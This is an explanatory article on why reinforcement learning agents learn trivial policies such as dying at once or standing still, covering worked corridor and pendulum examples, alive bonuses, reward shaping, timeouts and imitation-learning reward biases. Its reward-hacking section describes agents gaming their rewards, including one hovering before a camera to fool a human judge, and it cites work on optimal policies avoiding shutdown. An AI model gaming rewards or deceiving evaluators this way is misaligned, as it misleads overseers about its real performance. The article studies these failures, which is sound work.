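# Why reinforcement learning agents settle on dying at once and other trivial policies, and what varied experience does about it

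## How an agent learns from reward, and two ways it can end up with a trivial policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that the designer's code calculates as the program acts. Researchers use it to train programs that play video games, control robots and, more recently, answer questions in natural language. The program usually sees no examples of correct behaviour and instead changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. Sometimes it settles on behaviour that collects a fairly high total, or at least a less bad one than anything else it has tried, but defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a simulated robot falls over at once, or a game character walks into the first enemy. This can happen because the trivial behaviour collects the most reward possible under the reward as written, or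 because the program is stuck and can't get to a much better behaviour. A toy example small enough to work out by hand shows both cases.

### A corridor with a pit

Suppose an agent (the learning program) stands in a corridor with a pit one step to its left and a goal fifty steps to its right. Every step, left or right, subtracts 1 from its score, and reaching the goal adds points. Each position is a *state*, each move an *action*, and each change in score a *reward*. The pit and the goal are *terminal states*. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself with a reward of 0, so the agent gains and loses nothing after entering it. An *episode* is one run from start to end, after which the agent starts again. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it may include chance, such as "go right nine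 times in ten".

Training programs often also stop a run after a fixed number of steps, 200 in this corridor, so that a lost agent does not wander forever. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats such a run as a segment of a full episode, because no terminal state ended it. Under the rules of the task, an agent that falls into the pit receives no further penalties, whereas one stopped mid-corridor by the step limit would have kept receiving them.

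The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent earns a higher return by reaching it sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward would count. Unless otherwise stated, the sums below use γ = 1, which leaves rewards undiscounted.

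A step penalty also encourages the agent to finish quickly, which is the usual reason for including one. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) uses an example similar to the corridor, a grid called cliffworld, where the agent loses 1 point for an ordinary step, gains 50 for reaching the goal and loses 100 for walking off the cliff. The corridor initially has no such penalty for falling into the pit.

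### How the agent learns, and where its data come from

One family of methods learns values. The value Q(s, a) of action a in state s is the return that the agent can expect if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, estimates the values that belong to the best policy and corrects an estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η (r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

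Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, "max" picks the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there, and η sets how far the old estimate moves. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In the corridor, with η = 1, the agent learns the pit's correct value, −1, from a single visit because nothing follows the pit. The prize at first changes only the estimate for the last step before the goal, and the correction has to pass back through fifty estimates to reach the start.

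Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm makes actions that preceded better-than-usual returns more likely and the others less likely. Repeating this gradually raises the expected return. Murphy notes that for many common kinds of policy, this process provably converges to a *local optimum*, whereas Q-learning may diverge when it has to approximate its values. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, though a very different policy may do far better.

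In both families the agent's behaviour produces the data from which it learns. An image classifier gets the same training photographs however badly it performs, but an agent that has come to favour the pit sees only the start and the pit, so it stops learning about the rest of the corridor. *On-policy* methods, which include the basic policy gradient, are affected most because they learn only from what the current policy has just done. *Off-policy* methods such as Q-learning can use data collected by another policy, if it is available.

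### When dying is the best answer

Suppose the reward for reaching the goal is 20. An agent that walks straight to the goal loses 50 in step penalties and gains 20, for a return of −30. An agent that steps into the pit has a return of −1. Dying is therefore the optimal policy, and a perfect learner with unlimited experience would learn this sooner than a poor one.

Textbook grids show the same thing. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, works through a grid of three rows and four columns with two exits, one worth +1 and the other −1. Each move has a one-in-five chance of going in the wrong direction. The grid and exits stay fixed while the reward for every other square varies. When that reward is −0.04, the best policy takes a long, safe route to the +1 exit. Between −0.4278 and −0.085, it takes the shortest route despite some risk of landing in the −1 exit. Below −1.6284,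 it generally heads for the nearest exit, which from the starting square is the one worth −1. If the reward is positive, the agent never leaves.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent can choose death even when inexperience cannot be the cause. Their idealised agent, AIμ, knows its environment perfectly from the start, and they assign death a value of 0. If all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain death, AIμ takes that action. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids it. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore make an agent that avoids death seek it. The theorem does not cover the corridor, where the prize is positive and the outcome depends on how it compares with the negative rewards along the walk.

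Terminal states are not generally attractive either. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) considers optimal policies averaged over many different reward functions and finds that they tend to avoid shutdown, roughly because an agent that stays alive can reach more outcomes. In Pac-Man, for example, these policies tend to avoid immediate death, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the game's score. So when death is optimal, the likely cause is the particular reward function the designer chose.

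The discount factor also affects which policy is optimal under that reward. If the prize is raised to 100, the undiscounted walk returns +50, and with γ = 0.99 it still returns about +21.6. With γ = 0.9, the prize is fifty steps away and shrinks to about 0.6, while the early step costs keep most of their weight, so the walk returns about −9.4. The pit still returns −1, so dying is now optimal. A designer can therefore set a generous prize and still make dying optimal through the discount factor, which many people think of as a detail of the algorithm.

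### When dying is a trap for the learner

Keep the prize at 100 and γ at 1. The best policy now walks to the goal for +50, and the pit is a poor choice. But a novice does not have the best policy. Say that when it sets off to the right it reaches the goal in 2% of tries, by the direct route, and otherwise dithers until the clock stops it at 200 steps. Its average return is

0.02 × 50 + 0.98 × (−200) = −195.

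Compared with that, −1 looks excellent. The textbook site artint.info explains that a good action can look bad at first because its effect depends on what the agent will do later. Stepping right is worth +50 to an agent that can finish the walk and −195 to one that cannot. With a success rate of p, the average is 250p − 200, which exceeds −1 only when p reaches about 80%. The novice can reach that rate only by practising in the corridor, but until it does, entering the corridor gives a worse average return than −1.

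Let q be the probability that a policy-gradient learner takes the pit. Its expected return is −q − 195(1 − q), which rises by 1.94 for every percentage point added to q, so training pushes q towards 1. The agent reaches the goal in one episode in 100 at q = 0.5, but only one in 5,000 at q = 0.99, so it almost never sees the evidence that might have changed its policy.

Q-learning does not average over the novice's clumsiness, but it can still end up preferring the pit. In an example where all estimates start at 0 and η = 1, the agent tries the pit and records −1. It then tries both moves in the first cell to the right, finds nothing, and the better of those two estimates drops to −1. The next time it steps right from the start, the estimate for that step becomes −2, so the pit now looks better after the agent has inspected only two cells. Random exploration gives it a small chance of recovering.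 A common rule takes a random action one time in ten, which in a corridor with two moves means going against the current estimates one time in twenty. Where the estimates favor moving back toward the pit, the probability of taking ten steps to the right in a row is about one in ten trillion.

Charging the agent for dying changes the comparison.

| Reward as written | Walk straight to the goal | Step into the pit | Novice's attempt |
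|---|---|---|---|
| Prize 20 | −30 | −1 | −196.6 |
| Prize 100 | +50 | −1 | −195 |
| Prize 20, charge of 100 for dying | −30 | −101 | −196.6 |
| Prize 100, charge of 250 for dying | +50 | −251 | −195 |

With a penalty of 250, the pit returns −251, and the novice does better wandering in the corridor, where it has a chance of learning. The third row shows why checking only the best policy can mislead a designer. When the prize is 20, a penalty above 29 makes the goal the true optimum, but the novice keeps choosing the pit until the penalty passes about 196. A penalty of 100 would therefore seem to fix the reward, but the pit would still be a trap for the novice even though it was no longer optimal. Such penalties are a familiar remedy. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) proposes either a penalty for early termination or an alive bonus, which is a fixed reward for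 every step on which the episode has not ended.

### Reward hacking

The corridor with the small prize is a case of a wider problem. Designers rarely have a formula for what they want, so they write a substitute, a *proxy*, and the agent maximises that. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the proxy and badly on the real aim. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the letter of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and refers to a collection of about 60 examples. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the red block over. In another, an agent was supposed to grasp an object while a human judged its attempts, and it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared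 to be holding the object.

The best-known case is probably the boat race in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The designers wanted the boat to finish quickly, but the agent also earned reward for hitting targets along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same ones. Adding rewards like these to guide a learner towards a distant goal is called *reward shaping*. Murphy describes a form that avoids this problem. Each state has a score Φ, and a move from s to s′ earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Over an episode these extra rewards add up to a constant, so the ranking of policies does not change. This kind of shaping therefore cannot fix the corridor with a prize of 20, where the ranking itself is wrong.

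Formal definitions of reward hacking do not all cover the same cases. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) requires some state and action for which the proxy reward is far higher than the true reward. The boat meets this condition, but the corridor meets it only if −1 is much too small a penalty for the pit. If the fault is that the prize is too small, the proxy does not over-reward anything, and the agent still dies. Skalse and colleagues, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) reports, compare whole policies, calling a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy strictly above another that is truly better. The corridor is hackable in this sense with a prize of 20 and also with a prize of 100, because even then the written reward ranks certain death above the novice's attempt, which at least succeeds now and then. Hackability therefore does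 not distinguish a bad optimum from a trap, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes the related point that it leaves open whether the policy an agent ends up with is any good. Telling a bad optimum from a trap requires working out what the best policy under the written reward would do.

Pan and colleagues sorted the underlying mistakes into three types, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) lists as misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Roughly, a misweighting error means the proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions, as with the corridor's small prize; an ontological error means it measures the wrong thing in place of the right one; and a scope error means it measures the right thing over too small a range.

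Experts make these mistakes even in very simple settings. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 practitioners to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent could eat only when it was not thirsty, and its score was the number of steps on which it was not hungry. Of the experts, 53% wrote reward functions whose optimal policies failed the task. An easy mistake in this grid is to reward the agent at least as much for being hungry but not thirsty as for being fed. The best policy is then to go to the water and keep drinking. Booth and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the experts' tendency to grade each action by how good it seemed relative to the others, whereas the algorithm adds the grades up. For example, a penalty of 1 per step seems mild, but over fifty steps it outweighs a reward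 of 20.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the task's specification, and add that a very good algorithm may find an exploit that a poorer one would miss. A trap, by contrast, is more likely to catch the poorer algorithm. Better exploration or better data would lead the agent out of the pit when the prize is 100, but into it faster when the prize is 20.

### What "overfitting" means here

People often describe both failures as overfitting, a term from statistics for fitting the available data so closely that the result fails elsewhere. The agent may have fitted a narrow slice of experience, as the novice does when it draws its conclusions from the pit and two cells of corridor, or it may have fitted the reward as written rather than as intended. The term is loose in the second case, since an agent that dies for −1 when the alternative is −30 has not estimated anything incorrectly.

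There is good evidence that the first kind occurs in practice. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms* (2019) retraced the same sequence of value estimates with different amounts of data and found that more samples gave lower error on held-out data. More samples also led to faster learning and a better final policy. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared several possible reasons why agents learn badly from limited data in simulated control tasks. The main one was high error on transitions held back from training (a transition records the state, action, reward and next state for one step). *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested an extreme case by updating an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 data points. Almost a million new transitions did not repair the damage. These experiments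 show that training on a narrow set of data can do lasting harm, but not that the fitted policy must be trivial.

"Overfitting" also describes two other problems. The more familiar is that an agent memorises its training levels and fails on new ones. Zhang (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents generalised well once the simulated training environments were diverse enough. An agent that jumps into the pit has a different problem, because it has not solved even the level it trains on. Booth and colleagues apply the word to the reward function, which a designer can tune so closely to one algorithm and its settings that it works badly with others. In their study, 68% of the experts had done this.

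### What varied experience can change

*Correlated samples* are training examples that resemble one another because they come from neighbouring moments or similar situations. A thousand episodes that end in the pit on the first step contain the same transition a thousand times. The opposite is *experience diversity*, the range of states, actions and outcomes that the data cover. A designer can increase it by, for example, starting episodes in different places, keeping old transitions in a replay memory and training on them again, or giving the agent a bonus for keeping its choices spread out. PyTorch's *Debugging RL*, a guide for practitioners, suggests adjusting such a bonus when a policy narrows too quickly. It also warns that an agent may settle on whichever part of the reward is easiest to optimise.

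Suppose someone gives the trapped Q-learner a recording of a single successful walk. With the prize at 100, the last step before the goal is worth 99, the one before it 98, and so on back to the start, where stepping right is worth +50. That is better than the −1 for the pit, so the agent avoids the pit from then on. Fifty transitions are enough, provided they lead from the start to the goal. A basic policy-gradient learner could not use the recording so directly, because its own policy did not produce it. It would have to get varied experience by acting differently.

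If an agent whose prize is 20 learns from the same recording, the recorded walk returns −30. Q-learning values a step by the best continuation, which after one step right from the start is to turn back. The correct value of that step is therefore −3, for one step out and two back into the pit. Going straight into the pit returns −1, so even an agent with perfect estimates goes on dying. Starting episodes all over the corridor would make the agent look better than it is. From 15 or more cells in, walking on to the goal returns more than going back to the pit, so the agent would reach the goal from most starting places but still die whenever it began at the entrance.

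## A simulated pendulum that falls on purpose

The corridor is hypothetical, but a similar failure occurs in simulated physics, and one of the clearest cases is a rod on a pivot. Perttu Hämäläinen and colleagues, who work on computer animation, used the rod in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* to find out why it is so hard to make simulated characters move well. The rod starts at some tilt, and the task is to keep it upright by twisting it with a motor at the pivot.

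### A policy with one number in it

The simulation moves in steps of a tenth of a time unit. At each step the rod's speed ω and its tilt α from the vertical, in radians, change as follows, where τ is the motor's torque, or turning force:

ω ← ω + 0.1 (τ + 0.0981 sin α)

α ← α + 0.1 ω

The sine term represents gravity, which pulls a leaning rod further over. Each step adds a penalty of α² + τ², which is smallest when the rod stands exactly upright with the motor off.

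The policy is τ = θα, and the learner chooses only θ. A negative θ pushes the rod back towards the vertical, and a positive θ pushes it further over. Because θ is the only parameter, Hämäläinen and colleagues could plot the entire optimisation landscape as a curve of total cost against θ, averaging ten episodes from different starting tilts for each value. The lowest point lies near θ = −0.1, where the motor roughly cancels gravity. A second dip lies near θ = 0, where the motor does nothing and the rod drops and hangs. A learner that only moves downhill ends in whichever dip it starts above. Longer episodes make the second dip more pronounced, and a heavier penalty on torque makes it look nearly as good as the true optimum. Animators see the same problem in humanoid characters that lie on the floor because effort is penalised too heavily.

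A common remedy is early termination, stopping the episode as soon as the agent has clearly failed. Hämäläinen and colleagues stopped it when the tilt passed 2 radians, about 115 degrees. The hanging dip disappeared because the rod could no longer reach the bottom and stay there. But a new dip appeared at θ = 0.5, where the motor drives the rod past the limit, ending the episode and its penalties.

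The equations explain why the dip is there. A harder push gets the rod over the line sooner but costs more torque. For small tilts and a rod that is already falling, the total cost is roughly proportional to

(1 + θ²) / √(θ + 0.098).

The numerator is the penalty per step at a given tilt, and the denominator is the rate at which the tilt grows. The expression is smallest at θ ≈ 0.52, so the pendulum falls in a way that nearly minimizes the penalty.

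Whether falling is better than balancing depends on how long the episode lasts. With θ = 0.5, a rod that starts at rest with a tilt of 0.5 radians crosses the line after 27 steps, at a total cost of about 40. With θ = −0.1, the same rod sways slowly from side to side and never settles, because nothing damps it. Its total cost is about 27 over 200 steps and about 66 over 500. Falling is therefore only a local optimum at 200 steps, but it beats this balancing policy at 500.

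Adding an alive bonus removed the dip from the plots. For the 500-step episode, a bonus of about 0.055 per step is enough to make balancing the better of the two policies. By the same rough calculation, the dip at positive θ disappears only when the bonus reaches about 1 per step, at which point a slow fall starts to earn more reward than a quick one. A smaller bonus can therefore make balancing the better policy but leave the trap in place, as with the pit in the corridor.

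To avoid this tuning, Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest replacing the cost with a reward that is never negative, in this case e^(−α²) + e^(−τ²), which is highest when the rod is upright and the motor is off. With this reward, early termination created no dip. However, when they optimised a sequence of torques directly, without a policy, the reward version converged more slowly than the cost version.

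They also checked a three-dimensional humanoid whose neural network had over two million parameters. A landscape with that many dimensions can't be plotted directly, so they plotted two-dimensional slices through it, in random directions around the best policy found. These slices can easily miss a dip, but they don't make a smooth bowl look bumpy, so any bumps they show are real. Here too, stopping the episode when anything but a foot touched the ground removed local optima.

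### What a constant does to the return

Designers often assume that only differences between rewards matter, so that a scale from −1 to 0 is as good as one from 0 to 1. Suppose someone adds a constant b to every reward. Over an episode of T steps, the return changes by

b + γb + … + γ^(T−1) b = b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ),

or by bT if there is no discounting. When every episode lasts equally long, every policy gains the same amount and the ranking stays as it was. When the agent's own actions determine T, a positive b favours policies that live long and a negative b favours policies that die early. With γ = 0.99 and b = −1, for example, an episode of 27 steps loses about 24 and one of 500 steps loses about 99.

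Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is still harmless, because it multiplies every return too. Adding a constant causes trouble because the value of what follows death stays at 0. Dying can therefore only lower the agent's return when rewards run from 0 to 1, and can only raise it when they run from −1 to 0. The sign of the reward matters in the same way when a program learns its reward from demonstrations and the learned reward is always positive or always negative.

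### Death as a reward of zero for ever

Martin and colleagues prove this in general form, using a definition of death that needs no terminal state. A model of an environment normally assigns a probability to everything the agent might perceive next, and these probabilities sum to 1. Martin and colleagues let them sum to less, and treat the shortfall as the probability of death, meaning that the agent perceives nothing more and takes no further action. If the probabilities sum to 0.9, the agent has a 10% chance of dying.

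Their Theorem 5 relates this to the more familiar picture of death as a state that repeats forever with a reward of 0. If a second environment is identical except that the missing 10% leads to such a state, every policy has the same value in both. A designer who specifies no reward for death has therefore in effect set it to 0. To prove the theorem, they split all possible futures into those in which the agent is still alive and those in which it is dead. The first group has the same probabilities and rewards in both environments. The second group is missing from the original environment and adds 0 in the new one.

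If death has a value of 0, short proofs show that AIμ avoids certain death when its rewards are positive and seeks it when they are negative. The proofs assume that rewards are bounded, that in every situation at least one action has a value other than 0, and that some available action kills the agent immediately and with certainty, and so has a value of 0.

- If rewards are never negative, no action can be worth less than 0. The action whose value is not 0 must then be worth more than 0, so the agent does not choose to die (Theorem 7).
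- If all rewards are negative, every action that leaves some chance of surviving is worth less than 0, so the agent chooses to die (Theorem 8).

The second theorem requires an action that ends the episode immediately, so it covers only the pendulum's last step before the line. From a tilt of 0.5 radians, no single push ends the episode, and the rod first accumulates penalties over 27 steps of falling. That far back, the outcome depends on how the total penalty for falling compares with the total penalty for staying up, which is why the length of the episode mattered.

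Martin and colleagues also consider AIXI, an idealised agent that has to learn what its environment is like. It starts with a very large set of hypotheses about the environment, gives the simpler ones more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. One hypothesis describes the true environment, in which the agent may die. Another makes the same predictions about what a surviving agent will see but gives death zero probability. Theorem 10 states that the weight of the true hypothesis relative to this safe one can never rise.

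The proof is that each time the agent survives a step, the safe twin gave what the agent then saw at least as high a probability as the hypothesis that includes death did. If every step carries a 10% risk of death and the agent starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, then after 20 steps the odds of the deadly hypothesis against the safe one have fallen to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Considering only these two, the agent is now 89% confident that it cannot die. Only its own death could count against the safe hypothesis, and it can't learn from that because it would be dead.

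In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying goes to zero for the actions it takes (Theorem 11). It doesn't necessarily conclude that it is immortal. An agent that always stays back from a cliff sees the same things whether or not a jump would kill it, so it can go on believing that jumping would be fatal.

Ordinary training avoids this bias because it continues after the first death. When the simulated rod falls, the program records the fall and starts a new episode. Martin and colleagues also warn that their agents are incomputable, and that agents people can build may behave differently. They tentatively suggest that the result could be used for safety, by giving an AI system negative rewards so that it would shut itself down once it became capable enough, but they concede that a suicidal agent poses its own hazard.

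### Charging for death and paying for life

If death is worth 0 and living costs something, a designer can make death cost more or make living pay. For an agent that discounts, these come to nearly the same thing. An alive bonus b arrives on every step except the fatal one, so an agent that dies on step T collects

b(1 − γ^(T−1))/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ) − γ^(T−1) · b/(1 − γ).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second equals the amount that a penalty of b/(1 − γ) on the fatal step would subtract from the return. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step therefore ranks policies as a penalty of 100 for dying would, provided that only death ends the episode. A designer who raises γ to 0.999 so that the agent gives more weight to distant rewards also raises the equivalent penalty to 1,000, without changing the reward.

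The bonus and the penalty can still affect learning differently. The bonus arrives at every step, while the penalty arrives once, and the agent has to learn which of its earlier actions led to it. To set the size of the penalty correctly, the designer also has to know how bad the rest of the episode could have been. But a bonus of 1 looks harmless next to the other terms of a reward function, and people may not notice how much it encourages the agent to be careful.

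### Robots that stand still

OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test tasks, includes a simulated humanoid that earns 5 points for every time step on which it has not fallen over. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a humanoid that stands still throughout earns 5,000 points, minus a small penalty for effort.

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports that its method often produced policies that stood motionless for a thousand steps on several of the Gym robots. The method makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, tests both the change and its opposite, and moves towards the one that scored better. The bonus steered the search away from policies that fell early, but a robot has to fall many times while learning to walk. A clumsy walker that falls after 100 steps collects only 500 points in bonuses,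 a tenth of what it would get by standing still.

The humanoid can get stuck standing still even though walking earns more reward. The same method eventually found walking policies that averaged over 11,500 points, after Mania and colleagues subtracted the bonus during training and restored it only to score the finished policies. Across 100 random seeds, they then succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except a two-legged walker, where they succeeded 20% of the time. They also objected to the thresholds earlier papers had used for success on the humanoid, which were 2,500 or 5,280 points. A robot that never takes a step easily passes the first, and one that stands still and topples forwards at the end gets more than 5,000. Mania and colleagues used a threshold of 6,000.

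Dropping the bonus does not always work. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a two-legged walker ten times with each of three bonuses (0, 1 and 5) and tested all the results without the bonus. They used TD3, an off-policy method that learns both values and a policy. A bonus of 1 did much better than 0 or 5. With 5, the walker balanced but never stepped forward, and with 0 it fell forward and did not find a basic gait.

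It is unclear why removing the bonus rescued one method and ruined the other, since the simulators differed as well as the algorithms. Mania and colleagues guess that the task designers included bonuses to help policies that choose their actions partly at random, since such policies keep the robot moving whatever happens. A deterministic policy can collect the bonus by holding perfectly still. If they are right, the appropriate bonus depends on how the agent explores as well as on the task.

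Reda and colleagues saw the walker stand still again when they changed what its actions meant. The policy now set target angles for the joints instead of torques, and one fixed set of angles was enough to keep the robot standing. They got it to walk by varying its experience, first training it from a much wider range of starting postures for 180,000 interactions, then moving it to the normal start once it had a basic gait. It learned to walk under the same reward, so standing still was a trap here too.

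### Shaping, and the value of the last state

Potential-based shaping, which adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move, looks like a way to guide the agent without these side effects. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that did not have this form. In one such failure, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal rode in loops to collect its shaping rewards. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal.

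The guarantee has a condition that is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the extra rewards over an episode that runs from state s₀ to state s_N. Each potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

shaped return = original return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it does not choose where it starts, but it can influence where and when the episode ends. In Grześ's counterexample, one exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and another gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a starting state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above about 0.1 the agent prefers the exit with reward 0. Setting the potential to 0 wherever an episode ends fixes this. A state where one episode ends can keep its usual potential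 in episodes that pass through it.

The pendulum shows how odd the results can be without this rule. A natural potential is Φ = −α², which is higher the closer the rod is to upright. If the program keeps that potential at the end, a rod that crosses the line finishes with Φ ≈ −4, and the shaping acts as a small penalty for dying. Adding 10 to the potential everywhere turns that penalty into a reward, because the rod then finishes with Φ ≈ 6.

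Setting the final potential to 0 removes both effects and restores the original ranking of policies. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the original reward must then supply the incentive to finish at the goal rather than in another terminal state. Shaping can still help an agent that is merely stuck, but its initial estimates can matter. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learner on a 25-by-25 grid an ideal potential, the true value of every state. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were 0, but when they were 1 or −1 it had not converged after 100,000 steps.

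They also show how a constant reward relates to potential-based shaping. A potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state adds exactly c to each ordinary step, but because the potential must be 0 at the end, the last step receives c/(1 − γ). With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, the fatal step earns an extra 100. An alive bonus that kept the ranking of policies unchanged would therefore have to give a dying agent the discounted sum of all the bonuses it would have collected by surviving. Real alive bonuses don't do this, so they can repair a reward that favors dying.

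Robot designers face a version of this choice whenever they reward good posture. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares the two approaches for humanoid walking: direct shaping, which rewards the current value of Φ, and potential-based shaping, which rewards improvement in Φ. With direct shaping, a robot with good posture receives the full reward at every step, whether or not it goes anywhere, so the posture reward also acts as an alive bonus. With potential-based shaping, a robot that stands still receives (γ − 1)Φ, which is slightly negative if Φ is positive.

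### When the clock runs out

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that the agent's actions end the episode. Many episodes instead end at a step limit, often 1,000 steps, which also lets the agent see more varied situations. A program that records such a timeout as a death gives the agent false information about the state it was in.

The error enters through bootstrapping, which means using the agent's own estimate of the next state's value in place of rewards it has not yet received. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the correct rule for tasks that have no real deadline. After a move to state s′ with reward r, the agent should adjust its estimate towards

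- r, if the environment ended the episode;
- r + γ × (estimated value of s′), in every other case, including a timeout.

If a well-balanced pendulum receives a reward of 1 per step with γ = 0.99, its future would be worth 100 if it could go on forever. When the timer stops it and the program treats this as a death, the agent learns from that step that its position is worth 1. The agent cannot see the timer, so it cannot tell this step from others that looked the same, and its estimate ends up as some average of the conflicting values. With a reward of −1 per step, the error is reversed: the agent learns from the final step that a position worth −100 is worth only −1, which makes a poor position look better than it is.

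Pardo and colleagues tested the correct rule in a small grid with a limit of three steps, one goal worth 50 and a nearer one worth 20. A standard Q-learner always headed for the nearer goal, but with the correction it learned to go to the more valuable one. They then used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to train a one-legged hopping robot in episodes of only 200 steps. With the correction, the trained agent could hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Reda and colleagues later found large gains with TD3 too, especially for two robots that often reached the time limit.

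For tasks with a real deadline, Pardo and colleagues recommend telling the agent how much time is left. When the hopper had this information, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. Without it, and without discounting, the hopper stayed where it was and collected its alive bonus. Mania and colleagues saw the same behaviour, but here mishandled time contributed to it, so a designer who adjusted only the bonus might have missed part of the cause.

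Timeouts also interfere with learning from stored experience. As the agent improves, it reaches the time limit in different places, so the timeouts stored earlier as "deaths" no longer match where it would now run out of time. Earlier researchers had found that a large replay memory badly slowed learning in a grid task. Pardo and colleagues found that the size of the memory hardly mattered in that task once the agent bootstrapped at timeouts.

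This rule and Grześ's advice on shaping are each right for a different kind of learner. Grześ sets the potential to 0 even where an episode stops after a fixed number of steps. This is necessary if the agent treats the timeout as an end, because nothing after it will cancel the last potential. If the agent bootstraps, its estimate of the last state's value is already lower by Φ(s_N), because it learned that estimate from shaped rewards. The lower estimate cancels the last potential, so setting the potential to 0 would introduce the error it was meant to prevent.

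*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at timeouts, but not at true terminal states, as standard practice for off-policy methods. It also treats breaking a safety limit as a partial death. The simulation continues, but the program multiplies the discount factor by a number between 0 and 1, which is smaller for worse violations, so everything the agent earns afterwards counts for less. Here too, the effect depends on the sign of the reward. By itself, a multiplier of one half deters an agent whose future is worth +100, because the agent loses 50, but it encourages the violation if the future is worth −100, because the agent gains 50.

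## Imitation learners that end the episode early

In the corridor and the pendulum, a designer wrote penalties that gave the agent an incentive to die. An agent can have the same incentive even when nobody has written a reward. In *imitation learning*, an expert (a person or an already trained program) demonstrates a task, and the agent learns from the recordings. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Small errors then lead the agent into states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to copy and makes larger errors. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proposed a method in which the agent also practises on its own and a classifier supplies the reward.

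### A reward from a classifier

The classifier is a network that takes a state and an action and outputs a number D between 0 and 1. D estimates the probability that the pair came from the expert's recordings and not from the agent. Training repeats three steps:

1. The agent plays some episodes with its current policy.
2. The program adjusts the classifier so that D rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the agent's.
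3. The program turns D into a reward for each of the agent's steps, and a policy-gradient method changes the policy to earn more of it.

The method is *adversarial* because the two networks train against each other. As the agent improves, its pairs become harder to tell from the expert's, and if they match completely, the classifier can do no better than output 0.5 for every pair. On the harder of nine simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon's agent almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. It matched the expert on the humanoid, where behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%.

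Their derivation assumes that episodes never end, so adding a constant to the reward would change nothing. It also requires a reward that is positive everywhere. (Their paper defines D as the probability that a pair came from the agent. With D as defined here, their reward is −log(1 − D), where log is the natural logarithm.) But many of the simulated robots' episodes end when the robot falls, and the agent then receives no more reward.

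### Three formulas and their hidden constants

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, compared three formulas researchers use to turn D into a reward. All three increase with D, so they all favour expert-like steps over other steps, but they differ in sign.

| Reward per step | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | +0.11 | +0.69 | +2.30 |
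| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | +2.20 |

The first formula is never negative, so it contains an alive bonus and favours prolonging the episode, while the second is never positive, so it contains a step penalty and favours ending early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) calls these tendencies *survival bias* and *termination bias*.

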